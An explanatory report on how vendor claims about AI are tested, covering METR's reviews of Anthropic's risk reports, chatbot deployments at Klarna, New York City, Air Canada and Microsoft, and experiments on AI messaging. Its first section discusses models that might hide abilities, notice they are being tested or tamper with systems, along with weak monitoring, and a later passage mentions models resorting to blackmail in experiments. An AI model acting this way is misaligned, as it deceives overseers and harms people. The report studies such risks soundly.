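Vendors also make safety claims, which are harder for outsiders to test. The best-documented audits are of Anthropic, which publishes a risk report and has asked METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, to review parts of it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, considers, among other risks, whether its models might cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions, which researchers call misalignment. Anthropic judged the expected harm to be low. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that the company had raised its rating for the danger that its models tamper with an organization's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", citing the cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic acknowledged that its models might have stronger hidden abilities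 than it believes, and might realize more often than it thinks that someone is testing them. It also included a review of the assessment by Claude, its own model, which is not external validation.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's verdict in October. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

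A company can be right that its product is safe without having shown it. If a model is safe mostly because it isn't capable enough to do great harm, that reassurance weakens with each more capable model, and Anthropic releases more capable models every few months.

The review was modest. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after the company commented.

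METR has also reached mixed conclusions on whether AI is speeding up AI research to a dangerous degree. Anthropic's February 2026 report rated the risk of catastrophe from this as very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support that rating. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

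Anthropic's public claim may have understated how much its technology speeds up research. The company said in its public report in August that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it called it plausible that the speed-up exceeded that factor. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The public statement was therefore defensible, but "about 2" would have told readers more. Vendors usually gain by making their technology look fast, but a company that has promised precautions at a certain level of ability has a reason to report a figure just under it. Anthropic may also have been cautious because the estimate was uncertain.

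METR then made its own estimate in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a rate of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The staff figure would make a better headline, but it measures something different, since a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run.

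Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. METR also relied on the company's records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself. An audit of a vendor's evidence is weaker than external validation, though much better than no audit.

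Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, which is a further difficulty for independent testers when they do run the models.

### Which claims get tested

These cases are not a random sample, so they can't show what share of vendors' claims are false.

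Researchers tend to test claims that are bold and important. They tested products advertised as "hallucination-free" and Epic's model, which hundreds of hospitals used. Outside testers also examined Anthropic's claims about the hacking skills of its Claude Mythos model. Claims about more ordinary products, such as expense-report software, are seldom tested. A surprising failure is also easier to publish than a finding that a product works roughly as described.

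Independent tests can make vendor claims look less reliable than they are if researchers mostly test the claims they doubt. Suppose vendors make 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false, and researchers test 40 of the false claims and 10 of the true ones. Readers of their papers would see that 80% of the tested claims were false, although only 10% of all the claims were.

Vendors' choices can bias the record in the opposite direction. A company that expects a good result will open its product to testers, and one that doesn't can refuse, as Thomson Reuters did at first. If companies had chosen the 50 tests in the example, perhaps two would have failed, and the apparent failure rate would have been 4%. METR reviewed Anthropic because Anthropic let it, so readers can't use its verdicts to judge vendors that never asked for a review.

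To estimate how often independent tests confirm vendor claims, researchers would need to draw a random sample from a list of claims and fix the tests in advance. The 53 promotional videos that Zhu and colleagues collected would be a reasonable place to start, if someone bought the products and tested the claims in the videos.

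## Chatbot launches and what buyers do with vendor claims

Organizations often buy AI before anyone independent has tested it. Many then make their own claims about it to customers, shareholders or voters. Of the four chatbot launches described here, only Microsoft's came from an organization that sold AI.

### Klarna and the work of 700 agents

In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers buy now and pay later, announced that its new customer-service assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In its first month the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats. Klarna said customers were as satisfied as they were with human agents, finished in under 2 minutes instead of 11, and came back with the same problem 25% less often. It expected the assistant to add $40 million to that year's profit. OpenAI, which supplied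 the model, repeats all these figures in its own advertising, on a page titled *Klarna* that presents the company as a success story.

Klarna's announcement also influenced investors, lowering the share price of Teleperformance, which runs call centres. Fortune (2024) mentioned Klarna's reported plans to sell shares to the public, but the company's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, gave a different reason for publishing the numbers. In CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers* (2024), he said he wanted policymakers to know that AI was already replacing work.

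He also explained that Klarna employed no customer-service agents itself and paid outside suppliers for them. It had needed about 3,000 agents on average and now needed a little over 2,000. The $40 million was a forecast, the difference between what Klarna had budgeted for those suppliers and what it now expected to pay. The assistant was handling two-thirds of the chats, but 700 is less than a quarter of 3,000, so either the assistant took the easy chats or much of the agents' work wasn't chat.

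Klarna repeated the claim with its results that August, according to Reuters' *Sweden's Klarna says AI chatbots help shrink headcount* (2024). In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that this had lowered quality, as reported in The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025). He promised that customers could always reach a person. Klarna had begun a pilot with two agents who logged in from home to answer customers, and hoped to eventually replace its few thousand outsourced agents this way.

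The 700 workers were never on Klarna's payroll, though people often say the company fired them, regretted it and hired them back. Klarna did lay off about 800 staff in 2022, but Siemiatkowski told CBS News that none of them worked in customer service and that AI had nothing to do with the layoffs. Klarna also kept the assistant. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company was "very much still AI-first", and Siemiatkowski complained that the headlines about a reversal were wrong, according to OODA Loop.

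By then he was saying that the assistant handled 1.3 million errands a month, the work of about 800 people. That is about 1,600 errands per person. The original figures, 2.3 million conversations and 700 agents, come to about 3,300 conversations per agent. Errands and conversations may be different things, but an outsider can't convert one into the other, and the headline number depends on that conversion.

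Klarna's shares began trading in New York in September 2025, and that day Siemiatkowski again conceded that the company may have gone too far, according to Business Day's *Klarna CEO admits lender went too fast on AI* (2025). Two months later he told investors that the assistant did the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. CX Dive (2025) noted that customer service and operations had cost $50 million that quarter, up from $42 million a year before. Klarna (2025) gives $53 million and $44 million in its own results, also a rise of about a fifth.

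Both could be true. Klarna's active users grew by 32% over the same year, so it was spending less per user. But the saving is measured against what Klarna would have spent without the assistant, which only Klarna can estimate. Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, wondered how much of the claimed saving came from managing appearances before the share sale, but she has no better access to the accounts than other outsiders.

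The quality claims are harder to reconcile. Klarna reported no drop in customer satisfaction in its results for the first quarter of 2025, but its chief executive conceded in May that quality was lower. Average satisfaction can hold steady while service gets worse for customers with complicated problems, if few customers have them. Leggett thinks this is roughly what happened.

In February 2026 Fortune (2026) reported the claim as 800 agents and said Siemiatkowski expected Klarna's own staff to shrink from 3,000 to fewer than 2,000 by 2030 as people left. In August Klarna's *Q2 2026 Earnings Release* (2026) credited "AI-enabled productivity gains" with helping to hold down costs. On 17 November the company opened a waiting list for a new assistant that shops and books restaurants for its users. Klarna still makes claims about its AI, but it has stopped promising that AI can do the whole job.

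### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in October 2023. *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2023) said the chatbot would give them "actionable and trusted information" from more than 2,000 city web pages, including advice on avoiding violations and fines. The announcement also described the chatbot as a beta pilot and acknowledged that AI can give inaccurate results, but it did not connect this caveat to its claim of trusted information.

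Reporters from The Markup and THE CITY tested the chatbot in early 2024. Its answers told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips and suggested that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with government housing vouchers. It told shops they could refuse cash, which a city law passed in 2020 forbids. It also failed to give the correct minimum wage. A shop owner who asks such a question doesn't already know the answer, so she is unlikely to notice a mistake before an inspector finds the violation.

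Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City's AI chatbot* that the city kept the chatbot online. Mayor Eric Adams promised "the best chatbot system on the globe". His staff corrected some answers, seem to have narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would answer, and told users not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice. These changes made sense as a precaution, but they withdrew most of what the city had promised at launch.

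Some of the people responsible were aware of the danger. The Markup (2024) obtained a recording of a panel at which Kevin Kim, the city's small-business commissioner, mentioned a wrong answer from Air Canada's chatbot and said "That can't happen to government". On the same recording, a founder of Nuvalence, the contractor that worked on the tool, praised the city for always asking "How do we get to yes?"

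The chatbot was a small part of New York City's MyCity portal. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* concluded that officials had managed the portal and its contracts poorly. The city had spent $100 million on the portal, and its technology office wanted $81 million more.

In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and listed it among possible savings, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). He put its cost at about half a million dollars and admitted that cutting it would not close the city's $12 billion budget gap. Mamdani was blaming his predecessor, Adams, for the deficit, so he had as much reason to criticize the chatbot as Adams had to promote it. By 4 February, after more than two years of beta testing, the city had removed the chatbot and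 posted a notice that the test had ended.

### Air Canada's bereavement fare

Air Canada made modest claims about its chatbot. Its chief information officer, Mel Crocker, told *The Globe and Mail* in 2023 that the airline had started it as an experiment, to relieve its call centres of simple questions when, for example, a snowstorm disrupted flights. The airline got into trouble over a claim the chatbot itself made.

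After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back, then applied, and Air Canada refused. He had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", and the airline offered him a C$200 voucher.

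Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in February 2024, called this "a remarkable submission" because Air Canada was treating the chatbot as a separate legal person. He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He saw no reason why a customer should have to check one page of the site against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

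Air Canada said it would comply, and reporters soon found that the chatbot had disappeared from its website. Lawyers still cite the ruling in 2026, although the tribunal's decisions do not bind courts. The case is also a poor example of a language model hallucinating, because the chatbot was probably an older and simpler kind of program. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how it worked, but Moffatt used it a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT.

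The ruling is relevant to New York's disclaimers. A company that tells customers to verify everything its chatbot produces may reduce its legal risk, but the chatbot then saves those customers much less time. Vendors and buyers can't easily advertise a chatbot's answers as reliable while disclaiming responsibility for them in the small print.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Word, Excel, Outlook and other office programs. Microsoft launched it for businesses in November 2023 at $30 per user per month, on top of the ordinary subscription. The company advertised that 67% of users said they were more productive after 6 weeks, 70% after 10 weeks and 75% after more than 10 weeks.

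The National Advertising Division (NAD) examined these advertisements on its own initiative and published its decision in June 2025. The NAD belongs to BBB National Programs, a nonprofit through which the US advertising industry polices itself. It found that Microsoft's study measured users' perception of their own productivity, which was poor support for a claim that buyers would take as objective. It recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or state its basis. It also found that Microsoft used the Copilot name so widely that customers might not realize Business Chat needed extra manual steps to do what the other Copilot tools did. It found enough support for some claims, including that Copilot can summarize and rewrite documents. Microsoft disagreed with parts of the decision but said it would follow the recommendations.

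The NAD can't fine anyone, although it can refer a company that ignores it to the Federal Trade Commission.

People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks and were allowed to use AI tools on a random half of them. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR's later data suggest that newer tools do save programmers time, so the 19% figure is out of date. The trial is still a good reason to distrust surveys that ask users how much AI helps them.

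The British government ran two trials of Copilot in late 2024. The Government Digital Service gave the assistant to 20,000 civil servants, who reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade gave out 1,000 licences and also watched people do set tasks. Copilot users wrote emails and summarized meetings faster. They also made slides faster, but the slides were worse, and their spreadsheet analysis was slower and less accurate. The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had improved productivity. Both trials predate today's models.

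Buyers as a group were cautious. In January 2026 Microsoft told investors that it had 15 million paid Copilot seats, about one for every thirty of its more than 450 million business subscriptions to its office software.

### From cases to counts

These four cases became public because Klarna's chief executive likes talking to reporters, two newsrooms chose to test MyCity, Moffatt took a screenshot, and the NAD monitors advertisements. A traveller who believed a chatbot, lost $100 and gave up would leave no record. The cases are therefore good evidence of how a claim passes from a vendor through a buyer to the public and where it fails, but they provide no evidence of how often it fails.

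The same goes for companies that cut staff for AI and then reverse course, which the press calls the "AI boomerang". Bussewitz (2026), in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts*, writes that it is hard to know how often this happens, partly because companies don't always announce it. She cites Klarna and Ford. Ford said in June that it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after AI tools for quality control fell short. The people who told her that employers are rediscovering human workers included managers at Robert Half, a staffing firm, and SHL, which sells tests for assessing workers. They may be right, but their firms benefit if employers believe it.

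Surveys can at least start from a defined group. In August 2026 the consultancy McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* that 37% of companies saw any effect of AI on their operating profit, no more than before. The other 63% may still have gained from AI, since a firm can pass its gains on to customers through lower prices or spend them on better service. Many respondents would also struggle to isolate AI's effect in the accounts. Still, the flat figure fits poorly with promises of rapid transformation, because AI improved enormously over the same period. McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI, so a finding that most companies have yet to profit from it gives them a reason to hire McKinsey.

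### The 95% figure

The best-known figure about AI purchases comes from MIT NANDA, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that develops technology for AI agents. *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) reported that 95% of organizations were getting zero return from generative AI, despite spending of $30 billion to $40 billion. In August 2025 *Fortune* covered the report under a headline about 95% of corporate pilots failing. Technology shares fell that week, and commentators linked the fall to the report and to a remark days earlier by OpenAI's chief executive that investors were overexcited about AI.

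The figure spread partly because it is short, shocking and attached to MIT's name, and because it put a number on something many people already suspected. Economists cite the study too. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025) cites it as evidence that AI has had modest effects on whole organizations.

The study drew on a review of more than 300 public AI projects, interviews at 52 organizations, and 153 questionnaires from senior people at four conferences. It used these to estimate how far organizations had got with two kinds of tool.

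| Kind of tool | Investigated it | Ran a pilot | Put it into use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General chatbots such as ChatGPT | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Tools built for a specific task | 60% | 20% | 5% |

The 95% counts every organization that did not succeed with a task-specific tool, including the 40% that never looked at one and another 40% that looked but ran no pilot. Of the 20% that ran a pilot, a quarter succeeded. For general chatbots, four in five pilots succeeded. The headline about pilots was therefore wrong on the study's own numbers, though the team had encouraged it by also writing that only 5% of pilots produced substantial value.

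The 5% figure is also uncertain. If it comes from the 52 organizations in the interviews, it represents two or three of them. Even if the 52 had been a random sample, which they weren't, three successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 16%. An organization counted as a success only if users or executives had reported a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, so one that had measured nothing counted as a failure. The team called the figures only directionally accurate.

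The study also recommended buying systems that remember and learn from feedback, as it said successful companies do. It reported that buying from specialist suppliers works about twice as often as building in-house. The recommendation is close to NANDA's own work on agents that learn and cooperate. This doesn't make the researchers insincere, but people can use a sceptical number to sell a product as well as an optimistic one. Consultants, rival vendors and newsletter writers all had uses for the study's number.

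### What managers do with good and bad news

Middle managers often decide whether their organization uses a new tool. Merritt and colleagues tested how information about AI affects them. In November 2025 they recruited 1,995 managers through an online panel, half in the United States and half in Britain, and preregistered the analysis. Each manager answered questions about their team, then watched one of three videos, each about two minutes long. One summarized research on how AI raises productivity, another summarized research on how it displaces workers, and the control gave neutral facts about AI companies.

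The video on productivity made no significant difference on average, and the study ruled out an effect larger than 0.2 standard deviations on any main outcome. The video on job losses reduced managers' intention to adopt AI, and their willingness to argue for it at work, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. This means about two in three managers who saw it scored below the control group's average, compared with half if the video had no effect.

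The same video also lowered these managers' staffing plans by about 0.2 standard deviations, but they did not plan to replace staff with AI, since they cut back their plans for AI too. Managers who had been expecting to hire reacted most strongly. After watching the video, managers rated AI's benefits lower and its risks higher, and these two changes explained about equal parts of the drop in their plans for AI.

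Good news may have failed because it wasn't new to most managers. More than 70% felt positive about AI before they saw anything, and about three-quarters said their teams used it at least weekly. But among managers whose teams rarely used AI, the productivity video raised their willingness to argue for it by about 0.2 standard deviations. Vendors' optimistic claims may therefore work best on the buyers who know least about AI and are least able to check them.

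The result is awkward for anyone who sells AI as a substitute for staff. A claim like "the work of 700 agents" appeals to shareholders, but the manager who has to install the software may see it as a threat to her team. However, the experiment measured only what people said a few minutes after watching a video. Participants didn't buy or cancel anything, and it isn't known whether the effect lasted a week. The panel's members are also more comfortable with technology than the average manager, and the videos summarized research, while real buyers hear about productivity from salespeople with quotas.

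### Putting the claim in the contract

A buyer who doubts a claim can ask the vendor to put it in the contract. Business software contracts usually contain an "entire agreement" clause, under which the signed document replaces everything the sales team said beforehand. If a brochure promises software that never errs but the contract doesn't, the buyer may have no claim for breach.

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic sold their models to businesses on standard terms that offered them "as is", with no promise that the output was accurate, and capped the vendor's liability at roughly what the customer had paid over the previous twelve months. Suppose an insurer pays $60,000 a year for a chatbot whose wrong answers cost policyholders $400,000, and the insurer has to compensate them, as Air Canada did. It could recover at most $60,000 from the vendor, and probably nothing, since the vendor never promised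 correct answers. Liability kept sellers honest in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's laboratory market, but the vendors' terms remove most of their liability.

Under English law, a seller can't exclude or cap liability for its own fraud. In 2000 the broadcaster Sky hired EDS, a computer services company, to build a customer-service system, after an EDS manager assured it that EDS could meet a schedule he had no good basis for. The contract capped damages at £30 million. In 2010 the High Court found that the manager had lied. The judge doubted his honesty partly because of his business degree from a college in the Virgin Islands, which had awarded the same degree to a dog owned by Sky's barrister. The cap therefore didn't apply, and EDS's owner settled for £318 million.

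Few buyers can prove that a vendor lied, so a pilot on their own data before they commit is a more practical protection. The pilot needs enough cases to test the claim. If a vendor claims 95% accuracy and the product gets 17 of a buyer's 20 past cases right, the claim could still be true, because a product that is 95% accurate would do that badly or worse about one time in thirteen. If it gets 170 of 200 right, which is also 85%, the claim is almost certainly false for that buyer's cases.

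The buyer can then turn the pilot's result into a warranty. A useful warranty specifies the task, the test cases, who marks the answers and what the buyer gets if the score falls short. It also requires repeat tests, because vendors replace the underlying model every few months and the new one may behave differently. Vendors reasonably object that accuracy depends partly on the customer's data, as Epic did when hospitals complained about its sepsis model. A shared set of test cases can address that objection.

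Some vendors tie the price to results instead. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, has charged 99 cents for each conversation its AI agent resolves. Like a refund guarantee, this pricing gives buyers credible evidence of quality, because Intercom collects no resolution fees if the agent resolves nothing. But Intercom has counted a conversation as resolved if the customer leaves without asking for more help, which can include customers who gave up in frustration.

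Governments have begun to write such precautions into rules. In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies, in memorandum M-25-22, to test proposed AI systems before awarding a contract wherever practicable, and to pay for defined results. Its companion, M-25-21, covers "high-impact" uses, such as those that affect someone's benefits or safety. Agencies had until April 2026 to test these systems under realistic conditions or stop using them, unless a senior official granted a waiver. If a vendor won't reveal how its system works, the agency has to query the system and examine the output. Another memorandum, M-26-04, gave agencies until March 2026 to start requiring accuracy, political neutrality and vendor documentation in contracts for language models.

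Britain relies more on general procurement law. Since February 2025, the Procurement Act has required public bodies to set at least three performance indicators for most contracts above £5 million and to publish the supplier's results against them at least once a year. The government's *AI Playbook*, published the same month, tells officials to involve procurement staff from the start. A separate note allows officials to ask bidders whether they used AI to write their bids, and advises extra checks on the claims in those bids.

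Smaller public bodies have to do much of this themselves. Coyne (2026) suggests in *Cutting Through the AI Hype*, a University of Michigan brief, that they ask what evidence supports the vendor's claims, whether an independent evaluation exists, whether they can run their own test before committing, and what happens to them if the tool fails.

Written rules don't guarantee that anyone tests a chatbot before launch. New York promised standards for buying AI in October 2023, in the same announcement that launched its MyCity chatbot. A few dozen questions about tips, cash and the minimum wage, with the answers checked by a city lawyer, would have revealed the errors before the public found them.

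## Experiments on what AI messages do to beliefs

A pilot can show a buyer whether a product works, but not how the vendor's claims affected the buyer's expectations beforehand. Polls can't show that either, because people choose much of what they read and watch. Suppose 500 enthusiasts rate AI's usefulness at 70 out of 100 and 500 sceptics rate it at 30. A vendor posts a launch video that changes nobody's mind, and 400 of the enthusiasts and 100 of the sceptics watch it. The viewers' average rating is 62 and everyone else's is 38, so comparing the two groups in a survey would make it look as if the video had raised opinions by 24 points.

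If a researcher tosses a coin to decide who watches the video, both groups contain about the same mix of enthusiasts and sceptics. Both would average about 50 if the video had no effect, so any gap too large to be chance must come from the video. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends random assignment for studies of AI tools because people who choose to use AI differ from people who don't. Merritt and colleagues' experiment with managers also used random assignment.

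### Human-like wording

Critics often object when a vendor writes that its model "thinks" or "decides", because they expect such wording to make readers overrate the software. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 815 people in the United States with no background in computer science. Each participant read seven or eight pages of real articles, which in the main test were about either language models or recommendation systems, such as the software that suggests films on Netflix.

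The researchers had edited the articles into two versions with the same content. One version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said this of "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will replace human workers, how much safety testing can achieve, and whether AI is good for society. The questions gave 13 outcomes.

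An ordinary significance test can fail to find an effect, but it can't provide evidence that there is none. Hou and colleagues therefore used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data:

Bayes factor for no effect = probability of the data if wording has no effect ÷ probability of the data if it has one

A Bayes factor of 8 means that the data are eight times as likely if wording makes no difference as if it does. How sure a reader should then be depends on what she believed before. Someone who started at even odds should now be about 89% sure that wording makes no difference (8 to 1). Someone who thought an effect was four times as likely as no effect should be about 67% sure (8 to 4). The researchers treated factors between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive, above 3 as moderate evidence and above 10 as strong evidence.

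With the two technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, by factors of 3.8 to 9.2. It was inconclusive on the other outcome, whether AI will match human teachers.

These factors depend on how large the researchers assumed any effect would be, which was typically half a point on a five-point scale. When they halved that size, the number of outcomes with at least moderate evidence of no effect fell from seven to two for the articles about language models. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large effect of wording, but much weaker evidence against a small one.

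### Articles about catastrophe

Another 97 of the 815 participants read unedited excerpts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a *New York Times* article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and an Anthropic article about experiments in which AI models resorted to blackmail. Their rating of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points on a five-point scale, and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32. The Bayes factors in favour of a change were about 147,000 and 37, respectively. Their views on whether AI will replace human workers hardly changed.

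Hou and colleagues compared people who read about AI catastrophe only with their own earlier answers, which is a weak comparison where the questions changed between the two surveys. These readers' agreement that humans may lose control of AI fell by 0.14 points, but the statements in the second survey were more extreme, such as that humans may be unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell more, by 0.29 to 0.75 points, among people who read neutral articles. Compared with them, the catastrophe readers became more worried about losing control, by roughly 0.15 to 0.6 points. They also ended up about half a point more negative about AI's effect on society, because the neutral articles had made their readers slightly more positive.

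A change of opinion doesn't necessarily lead to action. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages on 1,063 people, in which warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them and warnings about human extinction had the least. In three other preregistered experiments with 10,800 participants, extinction warnings did not distract people from present harms such as biased software, a concern that critics of these warnings have raised (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*).

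### Language models as companions

Some messages that present AI as human-like change people's beliefs about it. In November 2024, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, randomly assigned 470 American adults to watch no video or one of three videos under five minutes long. The videos presented language models as machines, as tools or as companions with intentions of their own. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired.

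People who watched the companion video rated chatbots' capacities at 2.76 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. Their ratings were about half a point higher for both cognitive capacities (5.00 against 4.47) and emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62). Ratings of bodily capacities, such as tiredness, did not differ. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video mentioned. Still, the emotional ratings were low, so few viewers can have been convinced that chatbots have feelings.

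This is consistent with Hou and colleagues' result, because they changed only the verbs, while Chen and colleagues changed what the message claimed. The two teams also asked different questions, and a person can believe that a chatbot has intentions without changing their mind about jobs or safety tests.

Viewers of the tool video rated their trust in chatbot output at 4.77, while viewers of the companion video rated theirs at 4.31. A vendor that wants customers to rely on its product may therefore do better to call it a tool.

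In August 2025 the team repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and found a similar effect on beliefs. This time the participants also answered eight hard factual questions with help from a fictitious chatbot called Theta, which was wrong half the time. They gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, whichever video they had watched. The only difference was that people who had watched the machine video agreed with 57% of the answers in which Theta contradicted itself, compared with 62% across all groups.

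### Good and bad news about the environment

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested messages about AI and energy on a representative sample of 2,142 Americans. Some read a short text about how AI saves energy, others read one about how much energy AI uses, and a control group read neither. The researchers attributed each text to either a scientist or a news outlet.

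Participants rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The control group averaged 8.5, so people started out slightly favourable. The table shows by how many points the other groups differed from the control group.

| Outcome | Positive message | Negative message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief that AI helps the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Belief that AI is good for humanity | No clear change | −10.5 |
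| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | −4.2 (not significant) | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidies for AI-run heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |
| Likelihood of buying a chatbot subscription | +8.0 | No clear change |
| Plans to use AI in future | No clear change | −9.3 |

Reading one short text about electricity changed beliefs about the environment much more than support for regulation. Support for stricter rules was already 41.7 on the same scale in the control group, and it was little different among people who read the text.

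People who read the positive text, which was about energy use in buildings, became more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that consumers group different technologies together as "AI". If so, good publicity for smart thermostats also helps companies like OpenAI sell chatbots. But if the text had no effect, a difference this large would still arise by chance about once in 48 tests, and the team ran dozens, so the result needs repeating.

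The positive and negative effects aren't directly comparable in size. The negative text covered AI in general, while the positive one mainly covered buildings, which could explain why bad news seemed to affect beliefs more.

Whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist made a clear difference to only one of the many outcomes, a preference for fridges with AI. Every message made people feel slightly less informed about AI and the environment, by 4 to 5 points on a 100-point scale, perhaps because they hadn't realized there was another side.

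### "AI can make mistakes"

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment comparing the usual notice on chat websites, that AI can make mistakes, with fuller warnings for people seeking health information. Of the 500 American participants, 116 saw only the generic notice. The other 384 first went through cards that each described a risk, gave an example of a bad chatbot answer and explained what was wrong with it. Some participants got cards specifically about health, and some also got cards on why language models make such errors. Everyone then saw the same five scripted conversations about health.

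Trust averaged 3.13 on a five-point scale among people who saw the generic notice and 2.73 among those who saw the cards. The gap is 0.45 standard deviations, about the size of the job-loss video's effect on managers. Health-specific cards lowered trust by a further 0.26 standard deviations. Explaining the causes of errors lowered it by 0.21, but this difference was not statistically significant.

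On average, the cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot. Confidence averaged 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But people who knew more about AI did gain confidence from the cards. Those who knew least had trusted chatbots most at the start, and their trust fell furthest. The cards also shifted people's preferences from chatbots towards ordinary web search for medical questions and for help living with a health condition. They made no difference for emotional companionship, where people preferred the chatbot regardless.

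Every group in the experiment saw a warning, so it can't show whether "AI can make mistakes" has any effect. The researchers asked participants about their confidence, not their behavior, and didn't establish how much trust the chatbot deserved. One participant wrote that the examples were "substantially worse" than anything they had seen from a real chatbot. Like a demonstration that shows only successes, a warning that shows only failures can mislead people. The researchers disclosed that one of them sits on an expert council at OpenAI, though a finding that fuller warnings reduce trust doesn't obviously benefit the company.

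Other work also suggests that short notices do little. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,610 people talked to a chatbot that flattered them. A banner identifying the chatbot as an AI did not measurably change how they saw it. Banners that warned about flattery made the chatbot seem less objective, but its advice influenced people almost as much as before.

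### Why an impressive demonstration misleads

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) found in *Human Learning about AI Performance* that people expect a chatbot to struggle with problems that humans find hard, and that this expectation can be wrong.

Researchers collected 414 questions from an international school mathematics test and measured how hard people found each one. ChatGPT got 82% right and the human participants 67%, but ChatGPT was no more likely to fail the questions that people found hard. The researchers then paid 911 other people to predict how ChatGPT would do, with rewards for accuracy.

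The average prediction was 80%, almost exactly right, but people expected ChatGPT to do better than it did on easy questions and worse on hard ones. Their predictions explained only 0.2% of the variation in its results from question to question. A separate group of 222 people predicted how a randomly chosen human would do, and their predictions explained 39%.

Participants then saw ChatGPT's real answer to one question and revised their predictions for another. A success on a hard question raised their expectations more than a success on an easy one. A vendor that shows its program solving an Olympiad problem can therefore lead viewers to trust it with everyday tasks such as tracking expenses.

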